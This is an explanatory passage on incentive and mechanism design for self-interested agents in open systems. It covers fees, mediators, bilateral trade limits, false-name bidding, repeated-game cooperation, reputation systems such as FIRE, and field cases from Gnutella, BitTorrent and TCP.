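A fee just above 0.8 is enough because the better table is worth 1 to every owner. If its value *b* varies and only the owner knows it, a better fee is 1.8, the harm that one aggressive assistant does to the other nine. Turning aggressive would then gain *b* − 0.2 − 1.8 = *b* − 2, so an assistant would do it only if *b* was above 2, which is when aggression raises total welfare. A fee of 0.9 would fail to deter assistants whose owners value the table at between 1.1 and 2, although their aggression would do more harm than good.

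Getting everyone to sign is a separate problem. If the contract binds only its signatories, an owner who stays out while the other nine sign gets 2.8, so each owner would prefer to be the one who stays out. The owners can remove this incentive by making the contract take effect only if all ten sign, because a refusal would then leave everyone with 1 instead of 2. In an open system, however, an eleventh assistant can join later without having signed.

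The contract also needs someone to detect aggressive use, collect the fee and exclude anyone who has not signed. The booking service could do this on its own pages by making the fee a condition of entry. But it would have to define aggressive use, and owners could look for tactics the definition missed. Zlotkin and Rosenschein similarly assume that someone outside the negotiation can enforce a deal once the agents have publicly agreed to it. Two assistants that meet without a shared platform may have no one to enforce their deal.

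### A mediator for the booking service

A mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium without fining anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator as a reliable entity that offers to play on the agents' behalf, following a plan specified in advance. Agents can decline the offer and play for themselves.

Suppose a mediator offers to make bookings for the ten assistants. It announces that it will use the service with restraint if all ten delegate to it, and aggressively for those that did delegate if any refuse. An assistant then has three options. In the second row of the table, *k* is the number of other assistants that refuse to delegate but use the service with restraint on their own.

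| The other nine assistants | Delegate | Refuse and be aggressive | Refuse and be restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delegate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| At least one refuses | 2*k*/10 + 1 | 2*k*/10 + 1 | 2(*k* + 1)/10 |

An assistant never loses by delegating. If the other nine delegate, delegating is best. If any of them refuses, the mediator will be aggressive anyway, so delegating gives the same payoff as being aggressive directly. No group of assistants can make all its members better off by refusing together, which is the kind of stability Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly looking for. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they also proved that whenever the players' positions are symmetric, some mediator makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and achieves the highest total payoff possible under such an equilibrium.

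But the old equilibrium still exists. If nobody delegates and everyone is aggressive, one assistant that starts delegating still gets 1. Tewolde and colleagues, who also tested these devices on language models, combine existing results into a theorem with the same limitation. If some set of actions is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, both contracts and mediation can support those better payoffs in equilibrium, but the theorem does not rule out other equilibria in which the players do worse.

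This mediator is also fragile, because if a single assistant refuses or is offline, everybody becomes aggressive. A more tolerant mediator would choose restraint whenever at least nine assistants delegate. But then all ten delegating is no longer an equilibrium, since one of them could refuse, be aggressive and get 2.8. In the new equilibrium, nine assistants delegate and get 1.8 each while one free rides, and each assistant would like to be the free rider. The owners could lower the threshold as far as six and still do better than if every assistant were aggressive, but there could then be up to four free riders.

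The mediator needs less power than the enforcer of a contract because it doesn't have to catch or punish anybody. It only has to know which assistants have delegated to it and control their bookings. The owners must trust it to follow its plan and otherwise leave their bookings alone. Tewolde and colleagues give navigation apps as a familiar example, since drivers who let an app choose their routes allow it to coordinate them.

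*AI Mediators* (2025) argues for mediating earlier, when people design their agents, because an agent's success often depends on how other agents are designed. An owner who builds a cooperative agent risks a rival building one to exploit it.

### When buyer and seller both have something to hide

Paying agents to be honest is hardest when the money has to come from the agents themselves. Suppose one owner holds a restaurant table and another wants to buy it. The table is worth *s* to the seller and *v* to the buyer, and each knows only their own value. They should trade whenever *v* is higher than *s*, but the seller has a reason to overstate *s* and the buyer to understate *v*.

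The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism would make the buyer and seller honest about their values by charging the buyer the seller's value, *s*, and paying the seller the buyer's value, *v*. On every trade, it would pay out *v* − *s* more than it took in, which is the whole gain from the trade, and somebody else would have to cover the difference.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other mechanism avoids the problem. They assumed that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a certain range, and that the ranges overlap. Under those conditions, no mechanism can meet all of these requirements:

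- reporting honestly is each side's best choice if the other is honest
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider provides a subsidy
- trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does

The theorem covers haggling and sealed offers as well as mechanisms in which both sides report their values directly, because of the "revelation principle". For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a designer could build a mechanism that takes both sides' reported values, computes the offers they would have made in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mechanism already uses each side's best strategy against the other's. So if no mechanism with honest reporting can meet the requirements, no bargaining game can either.

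Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case in which both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They showed that under any voluntary, self-financing mechanism, the buyer's and seller's values must differ by at least ½ on average when trade takes place. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average difference would be only 1/3. The mechanism therefore has to give up some trades, and it loses least by giving up those with the smallest gains. If it allows a trade only when the values differ by at least *d*, the average difference is

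*d* + (1 − *d*)/3,

which reaches ½ when *d* is ¼. The best mechanism therefore allows a trade only if the buyer values the item at least ¼ more than the seller does.

The average gain per encounter is then 9/64, or about 84% (27/32) of the 1/6 that would be gained if every worthwhile trade took place. The mechanism blocks seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. Capturing the remaining gains would require an outside subsidy averaging at least 1/6 per encounter, which is as much as all the possible gains.

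A simple game achieves this 84% of the possible gains from trade. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + ¼ and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If *s* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they do not trade, although a price of 0.50 would have benefited both.

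The two sides can do better on average by knowing less, because they then have less to conceal. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, considers a buyer who learns only whether their value is above 1/3 and a seller who learns only whether theirs is below 2/3. Trading at a fixed price of ½ whenever both answers are yes gets them 89% of the possible gains. The most efficient arrangement he found gets them 97.5%. However, a buyer whose true value is 0.4 loses by paying ½, so owners would have a reason to find out more than the arrangement allows.

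The share of gains captured can be much lower when values aren't uniformly distributed. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, when the buyer's and seller's values are independent, the best voluntary, self-financing mechanism always captures at least half the possible gains, and for some distributions barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share was between about 32% and 74%.

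*A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021) describes that best mechanism as practically impossible to implement for a typical pair of distributions, and as often complex and unintuitive even when someone can compute it. The designer must also know how the values are distributed, which is difficult in an open system whose participants keep changing.

A simpler mechanism tosses a coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The designer needs no information about values, though the side making the offer must estimate what the other will accept. In the uniform case, the mechanism captures three quarters of the possible gains. Liu and colleagues report that its worst-case share over all distributions is between 1/*e* (about 37%) and about 44%.

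### One bidder under two names

VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy, assuming each party submits only one report. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that this assumption fails on the internet, where a bidder can get a second identity by opening another email account. Easily created identities can also help an agent escape a bad record, but in an auction they can benefit the agent in a single encounter.

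Take the two server slots again, and suppose that Maya now wants both and values each at 7. Ravi still offers 10 for the pair, and Tom has gone home. If Maya bids under her own name, she wins both slots and pays 10, since that is what Ravi could have had without her. If she bids 7 for the first slot as herself and 7 for the second as "Tom", the mechanism cannot distinguish this from the earlier auction with a real Tom. Each name pays 3, and Maya gets both slots for 6. (In the original example the rival offers 12, and the trick lowers the payment from 12 to 10.)

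She could do even better by exaggerating. If each name bids 10 for its slot, each pays 10 − 10 = 0, because the other name's bid of 10 is as much as Ravi could have had.

So far only the seller has lost, because Maya should have won the slots anyway. But if she values each slot at only 4, Ravi should win, since 10 is more than 8. By posing as two bidders who each offer 7, Maya still gets both slots for 6 and gains 2. The slots go to the bidder who values them less, and total welfare falls from 10 to 8.

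Changing the payment formula cannot solve this in general. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several items can always allocate them efficiently and also make honest bidding under one name dominant. With the figures from this example, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were such an auction, and that Maya and Tom are different people who each want one slot at 7, while Ravi offers 10 for the pair. Maya and Tom should win. Maya would still win if her value were 3.01, since 3.01 + 7 is more than 10, and the auction could not then charge her more than 3.01. A Maya with a value of 7 could report 3.01, so it cannot charge her more than that either. The same goes for Tom.
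2. Now suppose Maya wants both slots at 7 each, and Tom is absent. She should win both, and the auction cannot charge her more than 6.02, or she would pose as two people.
3. Finally, suppose she values each slot at 4. Ravi should win. But if she reports 7 for each, she wins both slots and pays at most 6.02 for something worth 8 to her. She therefore has a reason to lie, which contradicts the starting assumption.

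The trouble in this example arises because Ravi wants the slots only as a pair. Yokoo and colleagues proved that VCG withstands false names if adding new bidders to a large group never raises the total value by more than adding them to a smaller group within it. Here, adding Tom to Ravi alone doesn't raise the total, but adding him after Maya has joined raises it from 10 to 14. Auctions of identical items meet the condition if each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. False names may therefore pose little risk to an operator selling interchangeable slots to assistants that could use any number of them.

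In other auctions, the operator can protect against false names only by accepting some inefficiency. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of *m* items that withstands false names can achieve at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the highest possible welfare in the worst case. That is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine. In *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, Yokoo (2010) reports that he and others have designed a mechanism whose worst case matches the theoretical limit.

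An operator could instead verify identities, if it had the authority and could afford to. This would stop Maya from inventing Tom, but the real Tom could still collude with her. Suppose each of them values one slot at 4 and Ravi offers 10 for the pair. If they both bid honestly, Ravi wins. If they agree to bid 10 each, they win and pay nothing. Collusion also works in the single-slot auction. If the assistant whose owner values the slot at 7 agrees not to bid, the winner pays 4 instead of 7, and the two owners can share the 3 saved. Encryption can help bidders catch a dishonest auctioneer, but it cannot make an assistant bid when its owner has been paid to stay out of the auction.

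## Can repeated dealings and reputation sustain cooperation when agents can leave?

Contracts and mediators need someone to run them. Agents that expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate without either, because each can make its later behaviour depend on what the others do now. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* calls this influence of later rounds the "shadow of the future".

Suppose the ten booking assistants use the service repeatedly, and after every round there is a probability δ of another one. They all follow "grim trigger", which means they show restraint until one of them is aggressive, then are aggressive in every later round.

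An assistant that turns aggressive gets 2.8 in that round instead of 2, a gain of 0.8. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ), so restraint does at least as well as aggression if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.8, or δ ≥ 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44.

Restraint can therefore last even if the assistants expect, on average, less than one more round. The threat is credible because an assistant does best by being aggressive once the other nine are.

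The condition has to hold for every assistant, and in an open system δ includes the chance that the assistant itself will still be there. If its owner is in town for one night, δ is close to zero and the assistant will be aggressive. A known end date also undermines restraint. If everyone knows that round 20 is the last, nobody has a reason for restraint in that round. Restraint in round 19 then earns nothing in round 20, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

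Grim trigger punishes a single slip forever. The assistants could instead return to restraint after a fixed number of aggressive rounds, but this milder punishment works only if future dealings are more certain. If the punishment lasts one round, an aggressive assistant expects to lose only δ, so δ must be at least 0.8. If it lasts two rounds, δ + δ² must be at least 0.8, so δ must be at least about 0.52.

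### What the folk theorem allows

Game theorists call the general result the "folk theorem" because they knew it long before anyone published it. If another round is likely enough, every set of average payoffs that the parties could jointly produce is the outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each party gets more than the others could hold it down to.

In the booking example, the other nine can hold an assistant down to 1, so universal restraint qualifies. Many less attractive arrangements also qualify. One privileged assistant could be aggressive in every round and get 2.8, while the others accept 1.8 because any further aggression would bring everyone down to 1. This is stable if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is at least 0.8, even four privileged assistants could be aggressive in every round while the other six stay restrained and get 1.2 each.

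Aggression by all ten is the only equilibrium of a single round, and repeating it forever is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested agents can cooperate, but not that they will. Owners who know one another might agree on a good equilibrium in advance, but strangers who arrive one at a time have to guess which equilibrium the others are playing.

### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

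In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that he could look for good strategies. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. The fourteen submitted programs and one that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself.

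The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, while two programs that always cooperated would each score 600. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries and match lengths unknown to the players. Tit-for-tat won again. He credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy for other players to understand. Designers of file-sharing software later borrowed the idea.

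Tit-for-tat's victories depended heavily on the tournament format and on which programs entered. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from the first tournament to work out what would have happened if the 15 programs had played in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won in 11% of the 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, and the program that had originally come second won in 30%. Tit-for-tat came last when the programs were ranked by matches won, because it can never outscore its opponent. That ranking matters little to an owner who wants a high payoff and does not care whether the other side gets more.

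Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the tournament's surviving code and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. They also found that the original field suited tit-for-tat especially well. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a later tournament with 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions.

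Never defecting first seems to be the more robust lesson. The eight programs that followed this rule took the top eight places in the first tournament and 99.7% of the wins in Rapoport and colleagues' two-stage versions.

Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If two agents using it are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another mistake changes the pattern.

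### What openness takes away

Tit-for-tat relies on the same two parties meeting repeatedly and seeing what the other did. When ten assistants share a service, none of them can retaliate against just one other. An assistant that answers aggression with aggression lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.2, including the eight that did nothing wrong.

They may not even know which assistant to blame. If they can see only how well the service is running, they know the total amount of aggression but not its source, so they can only punish everybody. Accidental aggression then triggers the same punishment as deliberate aggression. If each of the ten assistants has a 1% chance of being aggressive by mistake in any round, at least one will be in about 10% of rounds. With a thousand assistants, it would happen in almost every round, and cooperation under grim trigger would collapse almost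 immediately.

In a large marketplace, a cheated party may never meet the cheat again, so other members have to do the punishing, and they need a record of who did what. Friedman and Resnick (2001) model such a marketplace in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each period, members meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. A fraction α of the members then leave, and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the full record of any name.

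If names are permanent, everybody can cooperate in equilibrium as long as α is no more than one half. Members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the previous period, and defect against anyone who did not. A member who always defects gets 2 once and nothing afterwards. A member who cooperates gets 1 per period for an expected 1/α periods, so members gain nothing by cheating if they stay for at least two periods on average.

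### Whitewashing and the cost of a new name

On the internet, however, a new name is often free. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) describes "whitewashing", in which users repeatedly replace their identities to escape the consequences of bad behaviour. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of an agent that sells shoddy goods, leaves as soon as it is paid, and later rejoins the system as if nothing had happened.

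Suppose the booking service bans the name of any assistant it catches being aggressive. An assistant that can register again for free could be aggressive in every round and return each time under a new name. As long as the other nine stayed restrained, it would get 2.8 a round instead of 2. To deter this, the service has to charge a fee for new names that offsets the gain of 0.8. The assistant pays the fee only if there is another round, so the fee has to be at least 0.8/δ, which is about 0.89 if δ is 0.9.

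An entry fee does not deter an owner who will never come back. The assistant has already paid it by the time it chooses how to behave, so aggression still gains 0.8. A deposit that aggressive assistants forfeit would work better, but as Friedman and Resnick point out, some central authority would have to decide who had misbehaved.

A fee high enough to deter wealthy members from cheating can also keep out poor members who would cooperate. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a tenth of the members leave in each period, so a cooperative member can expect total benefits of 10. A fee matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy members as to poor ones, so it would have to exceed 100 to outweigh a wealthy member's gain of 1 from cheating. No poor member would pay that much for benefits of 10.

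### Newcomers pay their dues

Even without a fee, members can discourage name changes by treating newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". When a newcomer meets an established member in good standing, the newcomer has to cooperate, but the established member sometimes defects. The newcomer then gets −1 instead of 1, and the established member gets 2 instead of 1. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to go through this again.

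With a large membership and very few mistakes, established members must defect against newcomers with a probability of at least

1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]

to deter cheating. If a tenth of the members leave in each period, this is about 58%. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, so the marketplace as a whole loses only 5% of the possible benefit.

The loss falls on newcomers, though. Their first encounter is worth about −0.05 on average, while established members average about 1.06 a period. Someone who expects to stay for ten periods will still join, but someone who needs the marketplace only once does better to stay away, even if they would have behaved well.

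Friedman and Resnick proved that when the membership is large and people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can do much better than one in which established members take from newcomers. Established members have to be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers themselves. Members cannot tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, so they have to treat both the same way. Taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create the gap, because established members gain part of what newcomers lose.

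A more lenient rule would be to distrust newcomers only after a period in which somebody had cheated. No newcomer would suffer under this rule in a small group that never made mistakes, but in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted.

People had developed similar customs on their own. Friedman and Resnick mention that a seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. People who traded cards for the game Magic online had to send their card first if they had no reputation.

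### FIRE, a reputation system without a centre

Friedman and Resnick assume a complete and accurate public record. In most open systems, each agent has to put together its own picture from scraps of evidence. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, presents a method for doing this called FIRE, which draws on four sources:

| Source | Evidence | Weight in the simulations |
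|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | The agent's own ratings of past dealings | 1 |
| Role | Rules from its owner, such as "trust agents that I also own" | 1 |
| Witnesses | Ratings from others that have dealt with the agent being judged, found by asking acquaintances | 0.5 |
| Certified references | Signed ratings from past customers, which the agent being judged collects and presents | 0.25 |

References have the lowest weight because an agent will show only its best ones, but they are available immediately, even to a newcomer that knows nobody.

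Ratings run from −1 to 1. FIRE averages those from each source, giving less weight to older ratings. In the simulations, a rating five rounds old counted half as much as a new one. FIRE also gives each average a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of recent ratings and falls when the ratings disagree. To combine the sources, it multiplies each source's weight by its reliability and takes a weighted average.

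Suppose Maya's assistant is judging a restaurant's booking agent, which it rated at 0.2 just now and 0.8 five rounds ago. Direct experience gives (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 = 0.4, and FIRE's formula puts the reliability at about 0.56. Say that the witnesses' average is −0.2 and the references' is 0.9, both with a reliability of 0.8, and that no role applies. The three sources then have weights of 0.56, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so overall trust is

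(0.56 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9)/(0.56 + 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.28.

Huynh tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 service providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each dealing was worth between −10 and 10 to the consumer, and the quality of service fell if the provider was far away. One group of 500 consumers used FIRE, another chose providers at random, and a third used SPORAS, an older system that collects everybody's ratings in one place. Huynh left role-based trust out of the tests because its rules depend on the application.

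Consumers who chose at random averaged about −1 per dealing. By their tenth dealing, consumers using FIRE were getting 5.53 and those using SPORAS 3.62, although after ten rounds FIRE used only about three ratings per judgement and SPORAS about sixteen. Huynh attributes FIRE's advantage to the greater weight it gives a consumer's own experience, which matters when the same provider serves some customers better than others.

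References made a large difference at the start. Consumers who used them were getting almost 6 by their eighth dealing, while those who relied only on experience and witnesses had reached just 2.57 by their tenth. FIRE's users still got between 4 and 5 when agents came and went, moved around and changed in quality at the same time, while SPORAS did little better than random choice.

These results show that FIRE helps consumers avoid bad providers, but not that it would make a self-interested provider behave well, because the simulated providers did not choose their quality. A bad provider stayed bad, or changed at random, however many customers it lost. A real provider would improve only if the lost business outweighed what it saved by cheating, and if it could not start again without its record. FIRE's users sometimes try a provider that has no ratings, and they estimate its value from the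 average provider they have met, so a provider with a terrible record would do better with none.

### False reports and invented witnesses

An earlier version of FIRE by Huynh and colleagues assumed that agents report honestly. In the version in Huynh's thesis, a consumer checks these reports after each dealing by comparing its own rating with the one each witness or referee gave. The reporter's credibility score is 1 minus the difference if the ratings differ by less than 0.5, and −1 if they differ by more. FIRE then ignores any reporter whose average score is zero or below.

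The check measures whether a report is useful to a particular consumer, which is not quite the same as whether it is honest. If a provider gives a witness special treatment and the witness truthfully praises the provider, the witness will lose credibility with everyone who gets ordinary treatment.

In the simulations, FIRE did about as well as it had with honest reporters as long as fewer than half of the reporters lied. SPORAS had no filter for false reports and did badly when reporters exaggerated their praise. In another test, each consumer gave false references to up to four favoured providers. FIRE easily detected gross exaggerations but had more trouble with modest ones. When every consumer lied grossly, praising its favourites and criticising the rest, FIRE rejected all the references and did worse than SPORAS.

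Huynh's liars were consumers with one name each. In an open system, a provider could invent its own witnesses, an attack that these experiments did not include. FIRE gave every unfamiliar reporter a starting credibility of 0.5. Suppose Maya's assistant hears from one proven witness with a credibility of 0.9, which rates a provider at −0.5, and from five names that the provider has made up, which all rate it at 1. If the ratings are equally recent, their average is

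(0.9 × (−0.5) + 5 × 0.5 × 1)/(0.9 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60.

After one bad booking, the assistant will stop trusting those five names, but by then the provider can create five more. References are even easier to fake, because the provider supplies them itself. A digital signature proves that nobody has altered a reference, but not that the signer is a separate customer.

Huynh notes that users can instead set a new witness's starting credibility to 0. Reports from invented witnesses then carry no weight, but neither do reports from honest new witnesses until they have proved accurate, so honest witnesses start at a disadvantage, much as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers do.

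Departures weaken the system too. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which uses FIRE as a benchmark, notes that when many witnesses leave, an agent with no experience of its own has to rely mainly on certified references, which are ratings chosen by the agent being judged.

### One lasting name per person

Requiring real names would stop whitewashing, but Friedman and Resnick object that many online groups could not work without anonymity. People in a support forum for AIDS, for example, need to know that their acquaintances will not find out about their illness. Others may want to keep their purchases private.

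Their alternative is the "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". An intermediary issues each person at most one such name for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a collection of forums. The name doesn't reveal who the person is. People may still use ordinary names, but the other members defect against anyone who does. Taking the lasting name therefore commits a person to keeping their record, and full cooperation becomes possible again without fees or dues. For software agents, the name would have to belong to the owner, since anyone can copy a program.

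The intermediary need not know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a "blind signature", with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
2. She signs the outside with her real signature and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before, signs the envelope without opening it, and returns it. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
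4. She takes out the letter, which now proves that the name is valid but does not show whose it is.

Encryption can do the same electronically. An intermediary that sees a new name appear could still guess that it belongs to the latest applicant, but applicants can protect themselves by waiting a random time before using the name.

Privacy also depends on how many forums an arena covers. If each forum is its own arena, nobody can connect a person's activities across forums, but a troublemaker expelled from one can start again in another. A single arena for all of them would prevent that, but it would also let anyone link everything a person does under the name they use there.

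The scheme also gives the intermediary a good deal of power over who can take part. Ordinary names remain available, but in Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium nobody uses them, because nobody will cooperate with someone who does. This in practice shuts out anyone the intermediary refuses or who cannot prove their identity to it. Limiting each person to one name also doesn't stop people from lending theirs. An owner with a bad record could pay somebody who never uses the marketplace to apply for a name and hand it over.

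## What have owners done in open networks where they could change the software?

On file-sharing networks, internet connections and the web, participants run their own programs and can gain by taking more or giving less than convention allows. Their behaviour tests the prediction that agents in open systems will maximise their owners' utility.

### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella, released in 2000, let people download music and other files directly from one another's computers. The shared resource was the files that users offered and the bandwidth to send them. A selfish user could download without offering anything, and the software did not penalise this.

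Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded the network's traffic for 24 hours and counted about 33,000 computers. Almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% offered 37% of all files. Many of those who did share had nothing others wanted. Of the computers sharing files, 63% never answered a search, and the busiest 1% returned nearly half of all answers.

This looks like self-interest, but the motive is uncertain. Gnutella hid who requested each file, so Adar and Huberman could not measure downloads, and some people who shared nothing may also have taken little. Slow connections do not seem to explain the pattern, since free riders were about equally common among customers of different internet providers. Sharing also carried a legal risk, because record companies could sue the few people who supplied most of the music.

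Adar and Huberman warned that such networks could collapse. Five years later, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that Gnutella's overall performance was getting worse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* disputed the forecasts of collapse, using mathematical models in which file-sharing networks worked well despite heavy free riding. This is plausible because downloading a file leaves the original in place, so one generous user can supply many others.

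If every owner had been self-interested and sharing had involved any burden or risk, nobody would have shared. About a third did, although the software could not reward them for it. The prediction therefore matched the behaviour of most Gnutella users, but not that of the minority who kept the network running.

### BitTorrent's exchange rule

Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent to make a user's download speed depend partly on what they uploaded, using a method described in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003). The software cuts a file into pieces, and people downloading it at the same time send one another the pieces they have. Each participating program, or "peer", uploads to a fixed number of others, four by default. It chooses the ones that have recently sent it data fastest, and reviews the choice every ten seconds.

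A newcomer with no pieces to offer would never get started under this rule alone. Each peer therefore uploads to one extra peer regardless of what it gets back, and picks a different one every 30 seconds. This also helps peers find better partners, and Cohen compares it to cooperating in the first round of tit-for-tat.

The rule gives people no reason to keep uploading once they have the whole file. Cohen reports that downloaders frequently stopped at that point, although the custom was to continue for a while. But the standard program kept uploading until someone closed its window, so many owners supplied strangers simply by being away from their computers.

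### BitTyrant, a client built to give less

In 2007, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues showed in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* that users could get more out of BitTorrent by changing their software. The standard program divided its upload capacity equally among its partners, so some received far more than was needed to get them to send data back. According to their model, a peer that sent each partner 100 kilobytes a second could cut this to 15 and reduce the chance of getting data in return by only 1%. Cutting it to 10 would reduce that chance by about 40%.

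They call the unnecessary uploading "altruism", meaning any contribution that a user could withdraw without slowing their own download. The word is a little misleading, because the program made that contribution whether or not its owner felt generous.

BitTyrant, a modified BitTorrent client, estimated how fast each peer would send data and how little it had to upload to that peer in return. It then served the peers that would send the most data per unit of upload. Suppose it can upload 30 kilobytes a second. One peer will send 30 in return for 10, another 40 in return for 20, and a third 45 in return for 30. BitTyrant serves the first two and receives 70, rather than the 45 it would get from the third alone. It cut its upload rate to a peer by 10% if the peer kept sending data for three rounds, and raised it by 20% if the peer stopped.

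Piatek and colleagues compared BitTyrant with Azureus, the most popular standard program, on 114 real "swarms", groups of people downloading the same file. With the same upload limit, BitTyrant was typically about 1.7 times as fast as Azureus, and in a quarter of the swarms it was at least twice as fast. It did this by uploading less to each partner and using the spare capacity to attract more partners.

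They then ran BitTyrant on all 350 computers in an experimental swarm. To their surprise, downloads were faster on average than with the standard software, as long as everyone still uploaded at full capacity. Fast peers need many partners to use all their capacity, and BitTyrant found those partners sooner.

The result reversed when the fast peers also held back any capacity that no longer improved their own downloads. Slow peers then took an average of 733 seconds to get the file, compared with 314 when fast peers uploaded all they could. Peers that could upload 100 kilobytes a second took 190 seconds instead of 108. Yet any one user still did better with BitTyrant than with the standard program, so withholding spare capacity created a social dilemma. Choosing partners selfishly had not harmed the swarm. A user gains from withholding only if they have another use for the capacity, such as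 a second download.

BitTyrant was free, and in a 2007 press release, *BitTyrant makes a turbulent entry into digital filesharing*, the University of Washington suggested that many of BitTorrent's estimated 80 million users might soon upgrade to it. But BitTyrant never became a common choice. Piatek and colleagues had already concluded that BitTorrent worked well because most people used the software as it came.

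A few developers had made the decision for most of those people. In April 2006, 82% of the users that Piatek and colleagues observed were using one of three programs, and 47% were using Azureus. Its developers would have had little to gain from a version that withheld capacity, because many of the people it slowed down would have been using Azureus too. They were in much the same position as a company that runs five of the ten booking assistants.

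Another explanation, which Piatek and colleagues attribute to Hales and Patarin, is that swarms with many generous peers tend to survive while selfish swarms do not, so generous users mostly meet other generous users, like the restrained assistants that share a booking service.

BitTorrent's designers could also have made the rule harder to exploit. *BitTorrent is an Auction* tested a program that divides its upload capacity in proportion to what each partner sends. The program downloaded faster than BitTorrent or BitTyrant when competing against either one. The paper also proved that, within its model, users could not gain by manipulating the program.

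### Slowing down on a crowded internet

When an internet link receives more data than it can carry, the router in front of it discards some of the data. A computer using TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic for decades, traditionally treats this loss as a sign of congestion and slows down, although the network generally doesn't force it to.

Engineers introduced this behaviour after the internet nearly stopped working in the 1980s. When congestion caused data to be lost, computers sent it again, which made the congestion worse. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California's Berkeley campus, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson proposed that each sender increase its rate gradually and halve it after a loss. The change spread through operating system updates.

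A sender can gain a larger share of a link by slowing down less after a loss. Suppose two senders share a link, increase their rates equally quickly, and both detect every loss. After each loss, the first halves its rate and the second cuts its rate by an eighth. Both rates rise by the same amount between losses, so in the long run they must also fall by the same amount at each loss. Half of the first sender's rate must then equal an eighth of the second's, so just before each loss the second sends four times as fast as the first and has 80% of the link.

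An easier way to get more than an equal share is to open several connections at once. If ten downloads with one connection each share a link equally, each gets 10%. If one of them opens four connections, it gets 4 of the 13 equal shares, or about 31%. Web browsers and download managers have long opened several connections at once, although browsers limit the number.

Christos Papadimitriou and four colleagues asked in 2002 what would happen if every sender adjusted TCP to maximise its own speed. The equilibrium was reasonably efficient with older versions of TCP but very inefficient with newer ones. The internet's stability therefore cannot be explained by assuming that self-interest is harmless.

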